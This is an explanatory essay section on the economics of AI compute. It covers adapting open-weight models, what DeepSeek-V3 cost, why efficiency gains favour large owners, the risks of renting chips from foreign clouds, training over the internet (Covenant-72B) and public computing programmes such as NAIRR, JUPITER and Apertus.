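### Adapting a model that someone else trained

People can also change a published model, for example to teach it a company's documents or a neglected language. Ordinary training stores about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips have to hold gradients and running averages as well as the parameters. For Kimi K3.1 Pro that would be 45 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 156 B300 chips.

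A method called low-rank adaptation avoids most of this by leaving the published parameters unchanged and training two narrow tables alongside each large table of parameters. A table of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers has 67 million parameters. Two tables of 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192 together have 262,000, or 0.4% as many. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so a researcher can adapt it this way on one good consumer graphics card.

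Having a model's weights doesn't give others the ability to make such a model from scratch. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights from open source, which includes the training data and code that others need to repeat the work. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Moonshot also needed a large stock of chips. According to its Kimi product site, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with substantially more computing used in the later stages of training.

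Users of open weights therefore depend on a few companies that own or rent many chips and choose to publish their models. If those companies stopped publishing, users could keep the models they had already downloaded, which is an advantage over renting access to a model, but they would have no way to get new ones.

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

Anyone who wants to train a new model has to hope that training gets cheaper. The best-known evidence that it does is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. SemiAnalysis gave it 94.1 points on a set of four tests, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

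DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China with slower links between chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that is $5.576 million. Meta had used 7 million chip-hours for its 70-billion-parameter Llama. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly half of what the Llama model needed. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers.

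DeepSeek said that its $5.6 million figure covered only the final run and left out earlier research and experiments, but many people took it as the price of a leading model. The figure also left out salaries and assumed a hypothetical rent for the chips. Buying 2,048 chips at the H100's release price would have cost about $70 million. If the final run made up the same share of research computing as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, DeepSeek spent roughly $25 million to $58 million on computing in all.

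That is still little for a model of this quality, but Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a CNAS report, argues that it fit a known trend. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, did not see money as the obstacle. Egan quotes him as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

Later Chinese models used more computing. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 used about three times as many operations as DeepSeek-V3. At DeepSeek's speed per chip and its rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that run would cost about $17 million. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its training compute as Kimi K2 did, according to *Kimi K3*, a page by a GPU rental service. Moonshot could have used this gain to train another model like K2 for less money, but it instead increased the model's size from one trillion parameters to 2.8 trillion.

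### Why cheaper training also helps the largest owners

Moonshot's choice is an example of an argument by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They describe a model's performance p as the result of two conversions:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The performance a developer gets for a given investment depends on the price of hardware, which determines how many operations the money buys, and on the quality of the algorithms, which determines how well a model performs after that many operations. As hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). A given sum also buys a better model (the performance effect), which helps the richest developers as well.

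Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubles about every two years. According to Egan, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability about every eight months. At these combined rates, the cost of a given capability falls each year to a quarter of what it was the year before. Two examples from Pilz and colleagues roughly fit this rate. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so each year's cost was on average about 27% of the previous year's. In 2022, the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 cost, which was at least $4.6 million.

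Suppose a small developer spends $1 million on each model and a leader spends $100 million. A model scores 10 points for every tenfold increase in what the money achieves, with the small developer's model today at zero. In the last column, we assume that the leader's spending grows 3.5-fold a year, as the cost of frontier training has since 2020.

| Year | Cost of matching today's leading model | Small developer's score | Leader's score, constant budget | Leader's score, growing budget |
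|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | $25 million | 6 | 26 | 31 |
| 2 | $6.3 million | 12 | 32 | 43 |
| 3 | $1.6 million | 18 | 38 | 54 |
| 4 | $0.4 million | 24 | 44 | 66 |

In the fourth year, the small developer has a better model than the leader has today. The leader still keeps a 20-point lead if both budgets stay the same, and a 42-point lead if its own budget grows. Efficiency gains therefore let small developers reach each capability later, but don't close the gap by themselves.

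Small developers could be better off than this on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a hundred times as much compute would barely improve them. But small developers could be worse off because leading companies keep many of their algorithms secret, whereas Pilz and colleagues assume at first that everyone gets the same improvements. Higher rental prices for chips have also offset part of the gain for small developers who rent them.

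The short lag of open models looks like evidence against the argument. At these rates, what the leaders can achieve with their money grows 14-fold a year, so a lag of 93 days corresponds to only a twofold difference. But LongCat-2.0 took about a ninetieth as much compute as GPT-6 Astra. If other Chinese developers are in a similar position, they are much closer to the frontier than one would expect from their compute alone.

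Part of the explanation is that following takes less compute than leading. A developer can skip experiments whose results are already known. It can also train on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation, which Egan describes as a way to get a comparable model with a fraction of the compute. Public benchmarks probably also make the gap look smaller than it is. Copying and distillation require somebody to have built the stronger model first, so they help a follower stay close but not overtake.

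### Renting chips from a foreign cloud

Renting chips lets a company or country train a model without building a data centre, finding the electricity or waiting for TSMC to make the chips. In normal times, customers can also choose between several providers, as Akimitsu's figures show, but the three largest are all American and subject to the same rules.

A chip lease can be cancelled quickly, as happened to Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Tencent had agreed to rent about 100,000 advanced AI chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia for five years, at an estimated $7 billion. This is about $1.60 per chip-hour, well below the October price of an H100, in return for a long commitment and about 30% of the money upfront. *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (Business Standard, 2026) relays a Financial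 Times report that Oracle cancelled the contract in November after American officials had raised concerns. Reuters could not immediately confirm the story, and neither company commented.

Tencent also faced pressure within China. Senior officials from its home province of Guangdong had visited the company and urged it to support Chinese chips. Stan (2026), in *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports*, adds that Nvidia had reportedly told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of their capacity. A renter can therefore lose access to its chips because of a decision by the cloud company, the chipmaker, the provider's government or its own government. The American licensing rule of 19 November has since made such leases even harder for Chinese companies to get.

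Losing access to rented chips is a greater danger when running a model than when training one. Once training ends, the renter can download the weights and keep them. But a company that serves millions of customers from rented chips loses its service as soon as the provider cuts it off, unless it can quickly move to other chips.

Countries friendly to the United States face less risk, but they also depend on its decisions. In May 2025, the United States announced agreements under which the United Arab Emirates could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year and build a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. A government with chips on its own territory is harder to cut off than a cloud customer, though it still needs American permission to import more. Egan recommends that the United States supply its partners generously but keep frontier training at home and with its closest allies. Under such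 a policy, most countries could run and adapt good models on American chips, but few could use those chips to compete with American developers.

### Training over the internet

Many owners can pool their scattered chips, but communication is difficult because chips normally share their gradients after every step. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters, so its gradients take up 288 gigabytes at 32 bits each. At 110 megabits a second, a participant would need almost six hours to upload them once, while the step itself takes about 40 seconds to compute.

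Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, explain how they trained the model over the internet anyway. Each round had four stages:

1. All peers start with the same parameters, and each trains alone on its own data for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes.
2. Each peer calculates how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round.
3. It sends only the largest changes, 64 out of every 4,096, and stores most of what it leaves out to add to the next round's changes.
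4. Every peer downloads the others' changes, averages them and applies the average, so that all have the same parameters again.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00. After 30 steps, one peer has moved it to 0.70 and another to 0.90. The changes are −0.30 and −0.10, which average −0.20, so both peers start the next round from 0.80.

Each change needs 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position. The 64 changes sent for a block of 4,096 values therefore take 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 131,072, about 146 times fewer. Because the peers also communicate only once in 30 steps, total traffic falls almost 4,400-fold. A peer uploads about 2 gigabytes per round, and the exchange takes 70 seconds, so the chips spend about 94.5% of their time computing.

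An ordinary home connection would be too slow, however. With 17 peers, each must download about 32 gigabytes in those 70 seconds, or some 3.6 gigabits a second. Lidin and colleagues give a limit of 500 megabits a second per node, which is consistent with that rate only if it applies to each of a peer's eight GPUs.

Strangers could join the run without permission, so the organisers needed protection against careless or dishonest participants. A program tested whether each peer's changes improved the model, and whether they improved it more on the data assigned to that peer than on other data. A peer that copied someone else's work would tend to fail the second test. At least 70 peers took part over the run, and an average of about 17 contributed to each round.

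The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Llama 2 had trained on nearly twice as much text, so the result suggests that rare communication during training does little harm to quality. But Llama 2 came out in 2023, and by 2026 the leading models were far better.

Consumer hardware can contribute too. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind require every participant to hold the whole model. It describes a way to reduce the memory each GPU needs and uses it to train a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 separate 48-gigabyte GPUs. *Agora* (2026) reports a larger public run, Pluralis-8B, in which 330 contributors with mostly consumer GPUs trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days.

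| Run | Who supplied the chips | Training compute | Same work on rented H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | about $50,000 |
| Covenant-72B | up to 20 peers at a time, with at least eight B200s each | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | about $0.9 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | one company, with more than 100,000 GPUs | 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about $1.8 billion |

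The figures in the last column are for H100s running at 40% of their top speed and rented at the October price of $2.74 an hour. At that speed, eight H100s could have done the work of the 330 contributors in about three months.

Covenant-72B was the largest pooled training run when Lidin and colleagues described it in March 2026, but GPT-6 Astra took about 2,000 times as much compute. INTELLECT-1, a pooled model from late 2024, took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, so the record grew roughly fivefold a year, about the same rate as frontier training. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but these don't suggest that pooled training is catching up.

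The main problem is finding the chips, and better communication methods can't fix that. Matching GPT-6 Astra in the roughly three months that Covenant-72B took would require more than 30,000 peers with eight B200s each. Anyone who owns eight B200s has hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars and could rent it out instead. The method may prove more useful to universities or governments that each have a few hundred chips and want to train a model together.

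### Public computing

Governments can also buy or subsidise chips for people who couldn't otherwise get them. In the United States, the main programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and students time on computers that belong to government agencies and companies. Congress approved $30 million for it in the 2026 financial year. CNAS compares this with the roughly $690 billion that the largest cloud companies planned to invest in 2026, or about $23,000 for every dollar of NAIRR funding.

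The comparison understates American public computing, because companies also donate computing to NAIRR and the Department of Energy separately runs some of the world's largest supercomputers for scientists. But $30 million buys little computing for a programme that supports several hundred research projects. If NAIRR spent all of it on H100s at the October price, it could keep about 1,250 running for a year.

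Europe, India and Switzerland have given their researchers and companies direct access to more chips. The figures below are from 2025. The last two columns assume that each chip is as fast as an H100 and runs at 40% of its top speed, and that all the chips can work together on the same job.

| Programme | Chips | Main users | Time to train a 70-billion-parameter model | Time to train GPT-6 Astra |
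|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, United States | about 1,250, if it spent its 2026 budget on rent | researchers and students | 5 months | 60 years |
| JUPITER, the European Union's largest AI machine, in Germany | about 24,000 | European researchers, start-ups and small companies | 8 days | 3 years |
| IndiaAI Mission | more than 38,000 | Indian start-ups, researchers and public bodies | 5 days | 2 years |
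| Alps, Switzerland | about 10,750 | mainly researchers | 17 days | 7 years |

India's position is weaker than its chip total suggests. The government subsidises the rental of chips that belong to many private providers, and the chips are of different types and in different places. It has concentrated some of them, for example by allocating 4,096 H100s to the start-up Sarvam AI to train an Indian language model. India's programme has about 26 chips per million people, while Switzerland has about 1,200 per million in its Alps supercomputer alone.

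Switzerland has gone furthest in using public chips to train a large model. In 2025, two universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 of the chips in the Alps supercomputer. Mozilla notes that the Swiss consortium published the data and training code along with the weights, so others can study and repeat the work, which they can't do with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

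Switzerland's Apertus is the clearest case of a small country training a large model without a technology giant. Training it took about as much compute as Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama from the year before, and was possible because the Swiss had already bought more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. They share those chips among climate researchers, physicists and many others. In 2025 the European Commission announced plans for several "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. One of these could attempt a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in under a year, but its operators would have to buy the chips from the same few suppliers as everyone else.
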